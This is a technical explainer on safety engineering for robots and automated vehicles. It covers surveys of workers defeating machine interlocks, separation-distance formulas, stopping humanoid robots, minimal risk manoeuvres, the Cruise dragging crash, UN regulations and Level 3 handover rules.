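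The enabling switch only permits motion. To move the arm, the worker must also hold down a motion key. DGUV points out that this key doesn't have to be fail-safe, so if the key is stuck, moving the enabling switch to its middle position can start the arm. DGUV wants training courses to mention this.

Low speed gives the worker time to react. If reacting takes half a second, an arm moving at 250 millimetres per second travels about 12 centimetres before the hand responds, and an arm moving at 2 metres per second travels a metre. Manual operation at full speed therefore requires a protected position for the worker, with at least half a metre between the robot and the fence. The switch protects only the person holding it, so anyone else who has to be inside the fence needs additional protection, such as a second switch.

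### Why workers defeat interlocks

A worker can defeat a door interlock by fixing a spare actuator to the switch, so that the controller registers the door as closed when it is open. Surveys suggest that workers often use bypasses like this.

*Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006), a study for the German accident insurers' federation HVBG, surveyed about 1,000 safety experts and investigated about 200 machines. HVBG, now part of DGUV, announced that tampering affected at least 37 percent of stationary industrial machines, permanently or temporarily. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) instead applies the 37 percent to protective devices, which is a different measure because one machine can have many such devices.

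A newer survey, DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* (2024), collected answers from 839 people, most of them safety professionals, between 2020 and 2022. On average, they estimated that workers defeat safeguards on 27.2 percent of machines, with 17.2 percent defeated for particular tasks and 10 percent permanently. Permanent defeats are especially dangerous because they endanger people who don't know the safeguards have been defeated.

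The drop from 37 to 27 percent may not be an improvement, because the 2006 study concentrated on metalworking, and the newer estimate for wood and metal companies is 39.6 percent. More than half of the newer respondents worked in or for large companies, where the estimate was 23.1 percent, compared with 37.1 percent in firms with fewer than 50 employees. However, 57.3 percent of respondents believed that defeating had become less common over ten years. The 37 and 27 percent figures rest largely on experts' estimates, and the newer survey recruited people through trade fairs, seminars and social media, so neither figure is a precise rate.

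Respondents could name several tasks for which workers most often defeat safeguards:

- troubleshooting and clearing faults (63.3 percent)
- setting up and adjusting machines (52.1 percent)
- repairs (51.1 percent)

In each of these jobs the worker may need to watch the mechanism move from close by, but opening the door stops it. If the manufacturer provides no safe mode for the job, or one too awkward to use, the worker may see defeating the interlock as the only way to find the fault. The 2006 announcement also gives making the work easier or faster as a motive.

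Of the respondents, 45.4 percent reported that movable guards, such as interlocked doors, were frequently or permanently defeated. For devices such as light barriers, two-hand controls and pressure mats, which generally get in the way less, the figure was 14.9 percent.

Half of the respondents reported a case in which a superior knew that a safeguard had been defeated, and only 16.9 percent could rule this out. Where superiors tolerated defeating, 36.8 percent reported that it had caused an accident, about twice the 17.9 percent elsewhere. Part of this difference results from the question itself, because a manager can only know about a defeated guard in a company where someone has defeated one. About a fifth of respondents had also seen manufacturers' staff defeat safeguards, and several reported that fitters had explained how to do it or that machines had arrived with substitute actuators.

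EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) attributes about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany to tampering and links the figure to the newer survey. That survey asked whether accidents had occurred, not how many, so the number must come from other data. The surveys cover machinery in general, with no separate figure for robots.

People's reasons for bypassing safeguards suggest that reducing the incentive would help. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* describes a tool that companies use to rate the incentives to bypass each safeguard and then consider special control modes with an enabling or hold-to-run device. A technician who is allowed to watch the arm move at 250 millimetres per second has less reason to defeat the door interlock with a spare actuator. In the German survey, respondents most often recommended safeguards that can distinguish people from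 machinery or detect tampering (72.4 percent) and a clear commitment from management (66.9 percent).

### A stop that works by radio

A wireless emergency stop needs a steady stream of messages that permit the machine to run, because mobile robots and wireless pendants can't rely on a cable whose failure stops the machine. If the machine kept running when the messages stopped, a failed radio link would make the stop button useless without anyone knowing.

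The transmitter of a wireless emergency stop continually sends messages to the machine, each with a sequence number and a checksum. Every valid message restarts a timer in the machine, while repeated, corrupted or out-of-order messages do not. When someone presses the stop button, the content of the message changes and the machine stops. The machine also stops if the timer runs out because the transmitter's battery has died, the machine has gone out of range or something is jamming the signal. It stays stopped until someone resets it, even if the signal returns.

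In a test cell that Ding and colleagues built around a humanoid robot, messages normally took 30 to 39 milliseconds to arrive, and the timer allowed up to 192 milliseconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.31 metres in that time. A shorter timer would reduce this distance, but brief interference would stop the robot more often. The researchers kept the robot within range of a single access point because switching between several would have required a longer timer.

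Communication was cut in four ways, three times each: by switching off the access point, disconnecting its antenna, unplugging the wired connection and halting the safety controller. The robot came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds in all 12 trials. This shows that the function works, but 12 successes can't establish a low failure rate, because they are statistically compatible with a true rate as high as 22 percent.

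### How far away a person has to be

A fence keeps people at a fixed distance. Speed and separation monitoring replaces it with sensors that track people and slow or stop the robot when anyone comes too close. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 gives the required distance, which *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring* reproduces:

S = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

- Sh is the distance the person covers while the robot reacts and brakes.
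- Sr is the distance the robot covers before it begins to brake.
- Ss is the distance the robot covers while braking.
- C is an allowance for how far part of the body, such as an outstretched arm, can reach into the area before the sensor detects it.
- Zd is the uncertainty in the person's measured position.
- Zr is the uncertainty in the robot's own position.

Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres per second, the speed the specification assumes when walking speed is not measured. The robot approaches at 1.0 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes in 0.5 seconds. The three allowances add up to 0.35 metres.

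- Sh = 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.5) = 0.96 metres
- Sr = 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 metres
- Ss = 1.0 × 0.5 ÷ 2 = 0.25 metres
- S = 0.96 + 0.10 + 0.25 + 0.35 = 1.66 metres

Under steady braking, the robot's average speed is half its initial speed, so the formula for Ss divides by two. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* uses the same simplification.

More than half of the 1.66 metres comes from the person's own movement, so a robot that stops quickly gains twice: it travels less, and the person has less time to approach. Each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 0.26 metres. Speed matters even more, because a faster robot also takes longer to brake. With the same deceleration of 2 metres per second squared and the same allowances, the distances are:

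| Robot speed | Braking time | Required distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.125 s | 0.75 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.5 s | 1.66 m |
| 2.0 m/s | 1.0 s | 3.31 m |

Published examples vary just as widely. In *Safe physical HRI* (2019), an arm with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a stopping time of 0.43 seconds needed 0.85 metres of separation for the person's movement alone. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives a total of 0.236 metres for a UR10e, a common collaborative arm, before adding the intrusion distance and the uncertainty in the person's position. That example assumes the arm moves at 5 metres per second and stops in 0.1 seconds over 50 millimetres. These inputs are inconsistent, because steady braking from that speed in that time takes 250 millimetres. Using 250 millimetres raises the total to about 0.44 metres. A company should measure its own robot's stopping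 distance with the heaviest load and at the highest speed it will use.

The formula also gives less protection to someone who is running. If the person in the first example moved at 3 metres per second, the separation distance would need to be 2.5 metres, so a robot that begins to stop at 1.66 metres could still be moving when it touches them. A system that measures the person's actual speed can allow for this.

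For a fixed light curtain, ISO 13855 uses the simpler formula S = K × T + C, where K is the approach speed, T the total stopping time and C the allowance for intrusion. With K at 1.6 metres per second and T at 0.6 seconds, the curtain has to stand 0.96 metres plus C from the hazard.

Some applications permit contact between robots and people through what OSHA describes as power and force limiting, which keeps the robot's speed, mass and force low enough that a touch causes no injury. Many cells combine this method with separation distances, so the robot works fast while nobody is near and slows to a speed that is safe for contact when someone approaches.

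### The 2025 robot standard and driverless trucks

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot itself and Part 2 its installation in a workplace. The 2025 revision replaces the 2011 edition and, according to The Robot Report, includes requirements for collaborative applications that were previously in ISO/TS 15066. ANSI explains that the American version treats "collaborative" as a property of the application, not of the robot. For example, an arm that can safely touch people with an empty gripper may injure them if it is holding a knife.

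ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025 Robots and Robotic Devices Safety* lists further changes in the revision, which sorts robots into two classes with different functional safety requirements, specifies a test for the maximum force of Class I robots, and adds cybersecurity requirements where they affect safety. The cybersecurity requirements matter because many limits on speed, force and position are now software settings. Raising a speed limit from 0.25 to 1 metre per second, by accident or through a network intrusion, is much like moving the fence closer to the robot, except that nobody can see the change by looking at the cell. OSHA advises trained staff to check these settings.

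ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, which move pallets and other loads around warehouses and factories. A truck typically carries a laser scanner that monitors an area ahead and triggers a protective stop when someone enters it. The area has to grow with speed. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 1 metre per second squared, a truck needs about 1.4 metres to stop from 1.5 metres per second, but less than a quarter of a metre from 0.5 metres per second.

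If someone steps out from between two shelves a metre ahead of the faster truck, the truck will still be moving when it reaches them, even if every part works. Slowing down at blind corners helps more than a better scanner, which still cannot detect people through shelves. The load also limits how hard the truck can brake, because stopping too sharply can throw it off.

Some mobile robots carry an arm. BSI, the British standards body, points out that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility, so designers of these robots have to consider the vehicle and the arm together. For example, the arm may reach beyond the area that the vehicle's scanner monitors.

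### Robots that fall when the power goes off

A two-legged robot falls over if it loses power while walking, so a Category 0 stop, which cuts the power, is itself a hazard. A flat battery can have the same effect. Ding and colleagues at Siemens call this the "fail-passive gap", because machinery standards treat a machine without power as harmless.

In their test cell, a Unitree G1 humanoid moved small cubes between two stations in a workspace of 3 by 1.5 metres, with a light curtain across the open side. When someone crossed the curtain, a safety controller sent a stop command by radio to the robot's onboard computer, which instructed the walking software to stand still. Engineers can use established methods to calculate failure rates for the curtain and the controller, but not for the last step. That step depends on a computer with no safety rating and on the manufacturer's proprietary balancing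 software, the kind of motion software that a factory arm's stop circuit bypasses.

Stopping too abruptly can also topple the robot. It can stop quickly with both feet on the ground, but if one foot is in the air it generally has to complete the step first. The robot took 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to stop, while detection, processing and transmission normally took about 0.1 seconds. The worst-case total was about 1.1 seconds, so the light curtain has to be at least 1.76 metres from the robot, before adding the allowance for intrusion. The robot may also be walking towards the curtain, so the researchers restricted its route and speed.

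The category of this stop is unclear. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare it to Category 1, but a robot that keeps balancing under power better fits the definition of Category 2, which ISO 13850 does not allow for emergency stops. A robot that knelt or sat down before switching off would fit Category 1 but would take longer to stop.

Ding and colleagues also describe a learned monitor that predicts whether the robot can still stop without falling and intervenes before that becomes impossible. The monitor may prevent some falls, but it produces a probability estimate, not the kind of failure rate that certification requires. For now, they recommend limiting walking speed and assuming that a fault in the balancing software will cause a fall, which physical measures must contain. One such measure is to keep people farther away than the robot could reach as it falls.

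No published ISO standard covers industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced, whether they have legs or wheels. BSI notes that ISO 3691-4 excludes them and that ISO 13482, for service robots, does not apply to industrial settings. A new standard for them, ISO 25785-1, had reached the committee-draft stage by June 2026, according to ISO's *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. ZDNet Korea reported in February 2026 that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were working on it and that Carole Franklin of the US Association for Advancing Automation expected publication around May 2028.

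The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It also leaves out robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by a person, so it would not cover a humanoid that someone steers remotely, even though that robot would fall just as hard. ISO plans a separate Part 2 on integrating these robots into particular applications.

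## Stopping without human help: the minimal risk manoeuvre

A driverless car, like a walking robot, must stay in control while it stops, so it drives itself to a standstill with whatever equipment still works. Engineers call this the minimal risk manoeuvre.

A Level 4 vehicle starts the manoeuvre without requesting human input, while a Level 3 car normally starts it only if the driver has not responded to a takeover request within about 10 seconds.

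### What makes a vehicle decide to stop

Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, collected nearly 30 reasons for starting the manoeuvre. They sorted them into three groups:

- The vehicle can no longer drive normally within its operational design domain. It may have crashed, lost power or its radio connection, or met sudden ice, fog or roadworks.
- The vehicle has reached the limits of that domain, or its sensors no longer supply reliable information.
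- Something has happened that the designers did not consider, or that exceeds the values they assumed.

Some of these reasons for stopping allow plenty of time, but others, such as black ice or a failed computer, arise without warning. A lorry approaching the edge of its mapped area can plan its stop several minutes ahead. Ferreira and Fallahi describe earlier research in which a monitor detects an approaching limit and restricts what the vehicle does before its driving becomes unsafe.

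A stop may also be unnecessary if the vehicle can slow down instead. For example, heavy rain might cut a car's reliable view to 120 metres. At 130 km/h, braking at 4 metres per second squared takes 163 metres, so the car cannot continue at that speed. At 100 km/h it needs about 110 metres to stop, including 14 metres for a half-second delay before the brakes act, so it can continue. The car has to stop only if the view shrinks further or if 100 km/h is too slow for the traffic around it.

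Developers have to set the thresholds for triggering the manoeuvre in advance. A cautious threshold causes more stops, each with its own risk, while a lax one leaves the vehicle less time and less working equipment for stopping. A 2024 study by Lee and colleagues, cited by Ferreira and Fallahi, found that both the timing of the manoeuvre and the stopping strategy affect safety after a fault.

The reason for stopping can make the stop more dangerous. Fog that obscures the view of a car's cameras also hides the stopped car from the drivers behind it.

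### Choosing a place

The best place to stop is usually off the road, such as in a car park after the next exit. The next best is the hard shoulder or the kerb, and then the vehicle's own lane. The international standard *ISO 23793-1:2024* (iTeh Standards, 2024) divides the manoeuvre into two basic types, a stop in the traffic lane and a stop on the road shoulder. It sets principles for choosing between them based on the state of the vehicle and the traffic, and covers changes from one type to the other.

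The surviving hardware limits the choice:

| What the vehicle still has | Best stop it can attempt |
|---|---|
| All driving functions, with a limit of its domain some minutes ahead | Leave the road and park |
| Steering, brakes and a view to the front, side and rear | Cross to the shoulder |
| Steering, brakes and a view to the front only | Stop in its own lane |
| Steering and brakes, but no working perception | Follow a stopping path stored before the fault |

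For the last case, the main computer can send its backup a new stopping path several times a second while everything works. If the main computer then fails, the backup follows the latest path. The car will follow the bend in the road, but it will not react to anyone who steps into the path after the fault.

When a vehicle can reach several stopping places, it has to weigh the risk of driving to each one against the risk of standing there. Suppose a car loses one of its two steering channels 3 kilometres before a motorway exit. At 90 km/h, it would reach the exit in two minutes. If the surviving channel fails once in 100,000 hours on average, the chance of losing it in those two minutes is about 1 in 3 million. Standing in a motorway lane for 20 minutes is almost certainly more dangerous, so the car should drive on to the exit. The answer changes if the car has lost its forward view, because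 every second of driving then carries a substantial risk.

Kröger and Brettin report a related proposal from earlier research to judge stopped positions by a combination of how often vehicles carry out the manoeuvre, how risky the resulting positions are, and how quickly someone resolves each stop. A fleet that makes 100 lane stops a month, each lasting 20 minutes, spends about 33 hours standing in traffic. Halving either the number of stops or the time taken to clear them would halve that total, even if the vehicles still stopped in equally risky places.

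The definition of the end state has a gap that affects all such rankings. Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) separates the condition a vehicle can attain from the condition one should expect of it. The attainable condition takes the automated driving system's own limits as given, while the expected condition depends only on the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings. If a car with working brakes and steering is beside an empty hard shoulder, but its software can only stop in lane, the attainable condition is a stop in lane and the expected condition is a stop on the shoulder. SAE International's definition corresponds to the attainable condition, so a less capable system has an easier standard to meet.

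### A stop from 130 km/h

UN Regulation No. 157, an older set of rules for cars that keep their lane automatically, permits speeds up to 130 km/h and has the car aim for no more than 4 metres per second squared of braking during the manoeuvre. The arithmetic for such a stop is simple:

- 130 km/h is 36.1 metres per second.
- Time to stop = speed ÷ deceleration = 36.1 ÷ 4 = 9.0 seconds.
- Distance = speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration) = 1,304 ÷ 8 = 163 metres.

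The car covers three quarters of that distance in the first half of the time. If the brakes take half a second to respond, it needs another 18 metres.

| Braking | Time to stop | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s² (ice) | 36 s | 652 m |
| 2 m/s² | 18 s | 326 m |
| 4 m/s² | 9 s | 163 m |
| 8 m/s² (near the limit on a dry road) | 4.5 s | 82 m |

Reaching the shoulder takes much longer than stopping in lane. Suppose the car is in the fast lane of a three-lane motorway. It slows to 80 km/h, makes three sideways moves of 5 seconds each and then brakes to a halt. That takes about 24 seconds and 500 metres, even if the car finds a gap immediately each time. The backup steering, brakes and power therefore have to last nearly three times as long as for a stop in lane, and the sensors have to cover the side and rear as well as the front.

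Braking harder shortens the stop but makes a collision from behind more likely. At 50 km/h on a city street, a car following one second behind is about 14 metres back. Suppose its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the first car brakes at 8 m/s², the follower would need a gap of about 25 metres to avoid hitting it. If the first car brakes at 3 m/s², the gap shrinks by only about 7 metres and the cars do not touch.

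*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier simulation of this kind, in which a remotely driven vehicle lost its connection on an urban road and braked in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. The researchers varied the braking and the follower's reaction time, and concluded that under their assumptions this fallback could count as unsafe. The result gives little indication of how often rear-end collisions would occur, but it shows why braking in a straight line is a poor default when the vehicle has no information about what is behind it.

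Brettin and colleagues argue that a stop made without analysing the surroundings should not be called a "minimal risk manoeuvre", because it would end in a good position only by chance, as any other movement might. SAE International similarly classifies a blind stop in lane as failure mitigation rather than as reaching a minimal risk condition.

### What the new UN rules require

The UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted Regulation No. 185 and a companion, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, in June 2026. Regulation No. 185 sets conditions for approving vehicles in countries that use type approval, where an authority must approve a model before sale. The companion is for countries with other systems, including the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, but it does not bind those countries directly. According to the US road safety agency NHTSA's *Notice and Request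 for Comment* (2026), each country is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of the text, and has to notify the forum if it cannot.

Both texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on fixed pass-or-fail tests. A Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained this in minutes reproduced in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks and summarises vehicle regulations.

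The fallback rules likewise specify when a vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how it gets there or where it ends up, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. Under the proposed guidance, the vehicle should be fully stopped with its parking brake on, possibly with hazard lights flashing. Examples of acceptable end states include stopping in lane, on the shoulder, after leaving the motorway or in the nearest parking spot. The guidance is still a draft, which the forum may adopt in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

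Other requirements narrow this freedom. According to comments to NHTSA from the US consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026), the draft global regulation requires a vehicle to be as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", handle failures and the edges of its operational design domain, respond properly to emergency vehicles and avoid unreasonable disruption to traffic. A car that stops in a tram's path beside an empty parking bay could breach the last requirement even though it has reached a mitigated risk condition. Without a numerical limit on disruption, the manufacturer has to argue in its safety case that any disruption is reasonable, and the authority has to judge that argument.

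In April 2026, SAE International proposed correcting a draft that had suggested one class of feature could meet a lower standard for its end state. Features with and without a human fallback would both have to aim for a safe location that complies with traffic rules after leaving their operational design domain, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026).

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* records a late amendment to the global regulation that replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in one of its tables. The new term makes it clearer that some risk remains, but it sets a weaker goal, because almost any stop reduces some risk compared with continuing to drive blind.

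In October 2026 the United Kingdom submitted a paper on open questions about the term, including how to define it, how to assess the risk and what the vehicle must do afterwards (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

### Whether to report a stop in a bad place

The regulation requires manufacturers to report certain events in service, including a failure to achieve a mitigated risk condition when necessary. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises an SAE proposal to revise this entry on the grounds that the regulatory text does not require a report when a vehicle completes its stop in an unsafe place, or when conflicts with other road users occur while it stands there.

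On this reading, a robotaxi that tries to pull over and fails because of a brake fault is reportable. If it stops as designed but blocks the exit of a fire station, the event is not reportable under this entry, although it might be under another if someone is hurt.

A practical argument supports SAE's position. The regulation does not define an unsafe stop location, so one company might count every stop in a traffic lane and another only those that caused a near miss. Comparing their totals would mislead regulators. But leaving out stops in unsafe locations removes the events that would reveal a poor choice of stopping place, so a vehicle that always stops in a traffic lane could still have a perfect record of reaching its mitigated risk condition.

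Reports could record the type of road, the lane, the speed limit, how long the vehicle was stopped and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, instead of calling the stop "unsafe". The industry has begun to agree on terms for this. SAE International's *AVSC Information Report on Automated Driving System-Dedicated Vehicle (ADS-DV) Stopped Conditions* (2025) provides a taxonomy of stopped conditions for driverless vehicles. The October 2026 papers listed by GlobalAutoRegs also include a European Commission proposal of measurable criteria for the classes of event that manufacturers report.

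Consumer Reports wants US reports to state whether a vehicle began a transition to a minimal risk condition, whether a system had failed and whether remote staff were involved. It also wants them to include the miles driven with the automation on, because counts alone cannot show whether one fleet stops more often than another.

### The Cruise crash: harm from moving again

On 2 October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked but hit her, ran over her and stopped. It then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph.

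Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise commissioned to investigate, traced the second movement to the minimal risk manoeuvre. The software had detected a collision but misclassified it as a side impact, and it had lost track of the pedestrian. It was programmed to clear the lane after a minor side impact, so the car tried to pull over with the woman underneath it.

The software had not correctly located the person and was not required to do so before moving the car. Each step followed from the one before, and pulling over is sensible after a scrape between two cars. A human driver who had felt the impact would probably have got out to look. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how the software responded after a collision.

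Tandon and colleagues include the case in their table of stopping incidents and note that the company did not fully disclose it at first. The case is weak evidence against stopping, since staying still would have prevented the dragging, but it counts against always preferring to pull onto the shoulder. After any collision that might involve a person, the vehicle should treat moving as a hazard until someone has established that nobody is under or against it, even if it blocks the lane.

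### What the record of bad stops can support

The other 11 entries in the table, from 2022 to 2026, give better evidence about stopping. In seven, a vehicle stopped or stood where it obstructed others, including a food-delivery robot that got in the way of a fire engine. The other four cover the Cruise crash, a vehicle that drove through emergency scenes, and two encounters with police.

San Francisco's transport agency reported that robotaxis repeatedly made unplanned stops in travel lanes and blocked buses, light rail and streetcars. A power cut in the city also left robotaxis standing in the road. During severe weather in Austin in 2024, several vehicles pulled over as a safety response but partly blocked traffic, in one case on a ramp. Tandon and colleagues add that such obstructions can limit how far ahead human drivers can see.

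In the Austin weather case, stopping may well have been the right decision. The weather had reduced what the cars could do safely, and they did leave the main flow of traffic, but they stopped in the wrong places. A map that marks ramps, fire station exits and tram tracks as places to avoid would help, and it requires no new ability to interpret a scene.

Tandon and colleagues conclude more broadly that vehicles need to understand people's instructions and accept human guidance during an incident. Their cases cannot show how common bad stops are. Five of the 11 entries come from a single account of a California hearing, and the table cannot include collisions that a stop prevented, which nobody reports.

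### When a whole fleet stops

On 31 March 2026, many of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, some on the city's ring roads. Police attributed the event to a system malfunction. Press reports claimed that the cars had lost their link to a cloud service, but the police finding does not establish this.

The difference affects how to judge the cars' fallback. A car with its own sensors and computers does not need a data link to detect the road or steer. If it loses only the link, it usually has time to drive to an exit or at least a shoulder, so a stop in a ring-road lane suggests a badly designed fallback. If a fault disabled driving functions inside the cars, stopping in lane may have been the best available option, and the main concern is then the common cause that affected so many of them.

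Stopped cars are also harder to clear when many stop at once. If ten recovery crews can each move one car every half-hour, clearing a hundred stranded cars takes five hours. A stopping place that is tolerable for ten minutes may be dangerous over five hours. A safety case that relies on quick help for each car must include evidence that this help is still available when every car needs it at once.

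Brettin and colleagues propose permitting remote operation only where the vehicle can carry out an adequate minimal risk manoeuvre by itself, if necessary with a separate system built for that purpose. In their example, a remote person guides a car through roadworks outside its operational design domain. If the connection degrades halfway, the person can no longer control the car, and the automated system was never designed to drive there. The car might hit a worker or brake so hard that another vehicle runs into it. Under the proposed rule, the developer would have to prove that the car can stop acceptably without the connection, instead of having to prove that the connection will never fail, which is nearly impossible.

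Regulators are only beginning to write rules for such events. In the October 2026 proposals to amend the UN texts, the European Commission suggested an emergency recovery plan for fleet-level failures, and the United Kingdom raised possible requirements for vehicles that do not receive expected remote support. China told a UN working party in January 2026 that its corresponding national regulation builds on the draft global text with additional and more detailed provisions.

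### When stopping in lane is still right

Despite these cases, stopping in lane can still be a reasonable choice. A vehicle in a tunnel or on a narrow bridge may have no shoulder to reach. A car that can no longer detect traffic beside it could hit a motorcyclist while changing lanes. If someone may be under the vehicle, as in the Cruise crash, any movement may injure them further.

Speed also matters a great deal. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 18 metres to stop from 30 km/h and about nine times as far from 130 km/h. A stopped car with its hazard lights on is mostly a nuisance on a slow, well-lit street, unless an ambulance needs to pass, but on an unlit motorway it can cause a fatal crash.

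A car with a serious fault cannot simply drive on, so the choice is between stopping in its lane and stopping somewhere else it can still reach. Critics of lane stops sometimes compare them instead with a car that has no fault and keeps driving. Kröger and Brettin likewise describe the minimal risk condition as the state with the least risk in the current situation, which is not necessarily a safe one. A developer can defend a stop in lane by showing that the car could not reach a better place. The defence is weaker if the car could not get there only because the developer had not built the ability to do so.

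### Leaving the stopped state

Restarting also carries risk. EU rules, as quoted by Kröger and Brettin, allow a fully automated vehicle to leave its minimal risk condition only after self-checks, an on-board operator or a remote operator confirm that the cause of the stop is gone. ISO 23793-1 is stricter and always requires human interaction before the vehicle resumes. In Germany and Switzerland, a remote operator checks the manoeuvres the vehicle proposes for rejoining traffic. If the vehicle cannot move away by itself, Swiss rules allow only a driver on site to move it.

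Kröger and Brettin find that regulations and standards say much less about what happens after the stop than about the stop itself. They give the example of a partial failure, in which a car has lost one of its two power supplies. The car may still drive well, but if the second supply fails, it may be unable to carry out another minimal risk manoeuvre. Leaving it in a live lane is risky, and so is sending it back into fast traffic. A short, slow trip to the nearest parking place may be the best compromise, but the EU, German and Swiss rules do not specify who may authorise it, how far the car may go or at what speed.

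## Handing control to the person in the driver's seat

A Level 3 car normally stops by itself only when a handover to its driver has failed. On an ordinary trip, the driver switches the automation on, does something else for a while and then resumes driving, by choice or because the car has issued a takeover request. The car has to give up control easily enough that a driver who has seen a danger can act in time, but not so easily that a bump on the steering wheel can leave nobody driving.

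*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets detailed rules for transferring control between the vehicle and the driver. It fixes the order of events and some of the times, but leaves several thresholds to the manufacturer.

### Before the automation switches on

The system is off whenever the driver starts the car, and only a deliberate action by the driver can switch it on. Even then, it becomes active only if all of these conditions hold:

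- The driver is in the seat with the belt fastened.
- The driver is available to take over.
- No fault affects the system's safe operation.
- The recorder that logs who is driving works.
- The weather and the road allow automated driving.
- The system has passed its self-check.
- The road bans pedestrians and cyclists and has a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic.

When one of these conditions lapses, a car at 130 km/h generally has to keep driving and issue a takeover request, unlike a robot that stops when someone opens its cell door.

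The driver's availability is the hardest condition to check. The car must detect at least two signs of it within the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a conscious head movement or the use of a control that only the driver can reach. Otherwise it gives a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it issues a takeover request. If the driver unfastens the belt or leaves the seat for more than a second, the car issues the request without that delay.

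Suppose a driver loses consciousness just after showing both signs. The car may take 30 seconds to detect this, warn for 15 seconds and then wait at least 10 more before it begins to stop. At 130 km/h it covers about 2 kilometres in those 55 seconds. The car still steers and brakes for traffic, so the delay is far less dangerous than it would be in a Level 2 car. A manufacturer may also choose shorter intervals.

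### Telling a deliberate override from a knocked wheel

The driver can switch the system off with the same control that switched it on. To prevent accidental use, the manufacturer can require a double press, a long press or two presses at once. The car must also make sure the driver is steering at that moment, for example by having the switch on the wheel.

In an emergency, people are more likely to grab the wheel or hit the brake. Steering input overrides the system when it exceeds set thresholds for torque and duration. If a manufacturer chooses 3 newton metres for 0.3 seconds, a knee that bumps the wheel might produce 5 newton metres, but only for 0.1 seconds, so the system keeps steering. A driver who pulls the rim of a 38-centimetre wheel with 20 newtons applies 3.8 newton metres and gains control after 0.3 seconds. At 130 km/h, the car travels 11 metres in that time. Lowering either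 threshold makes a deliberate override quicker and an accidental one more likely.

The regulation gives no values for the threshold, and the manufacturer has to justify its choice to the organisation that tests the car for approval. The threshold must also vary with the driver's attention. The car may treat drivers as attentive if they are looking mainly at the road or the mirrors, or if their head movements are mainly directed at driving. Someone looking at a phone could then have to pull harder than someone looking ahead.

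The brake pedal overrides the system's speed control when the driver brakes harder than the system. The accelerator may also override it, but the car must still meet its safety requirements. Neither pedal switches the system off unless the driver is also holding the wheel, so pressing the brake by accident does not leave the steering unattended.

| What the driver does | What the car does |
|---|---|
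| Steers beyond the threshold while holding the wheel | Switches the system off |
| Brakes harder than the system while holding the wheel | Switches the system off |
| Brakes harder than the system with hands off the wheel | Brakes as asked, keeps steering and issues a takeover request |
| Operates the indicator deliberately | Issues a takeover request |
| Takes hold of the wheel after a takeover request, looking at the road | Switches the system off |
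| Takes hold of the wheel after a takeover request, looking at a phone | Keeps driving |

According to the regulation's introduction, the driver can override the system at any time, but the detailed provisions contain exceptions. The car may weaken or ignore the driver's input if it would create an imminent risk of collision. During an emergency manoeuvre, the car may also delay switching the system off until the danger has passed. This is looser than SAE International's description of Level 3, in which the system releases control immediately.

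The exceptions make sense when a driver wakes suddenly and swerves towards a lorry in the next lane, but they could do harm if the driver is steering around something the sensors have missed. The car must therefore record every case in which it reduced or suppressed the driver's input, so that investigators can at least determine afterwards whether the car was right to intervene.

Once the system is off, the car must not switch automatically to another function that continuously steers or controls speed, such as Level 2 lane keeping. A driver who has just taken over could easily misjudge how much of the driving that function is still doing. The car is allowed to reduce its steering support gradually, and emergency braking and stability control stay on.

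### From the request to the stop

The system issues a takeover request, which the regulation calls a "transition demand", for planned events, such as reaching the driver's motorway exit, and for unplanned ones, such as roadworks, missing lane markings, bad weather or a load that has fallen from a lorry. It also issues a request immediately if a fault keeps it from meeting the regulation.

If nobody responds, the sequence at 130 km/h runs as follows, assuming that the car holds its speed until it begins to stop:

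| Time after the request | What the car does | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Shows a picture of hands on a wheel, adds a sound or vibration, and suspends films and games on its own displays | 0 m |
| 4 s at the latest | Escalates the warning, which must now include something the driver can feel | 144 m |
| 10 s at the earliest | Begins the minimal risk manoeuvre and switches on the hazard lights | 361 m |
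| About 19 s | Stands still after braking at 4 m/s² | 524 m |

For a planned event, the car has to make the request early enough to stop before the event if the driver does nothing. With these figures, that means at least 524 metres before the exit.

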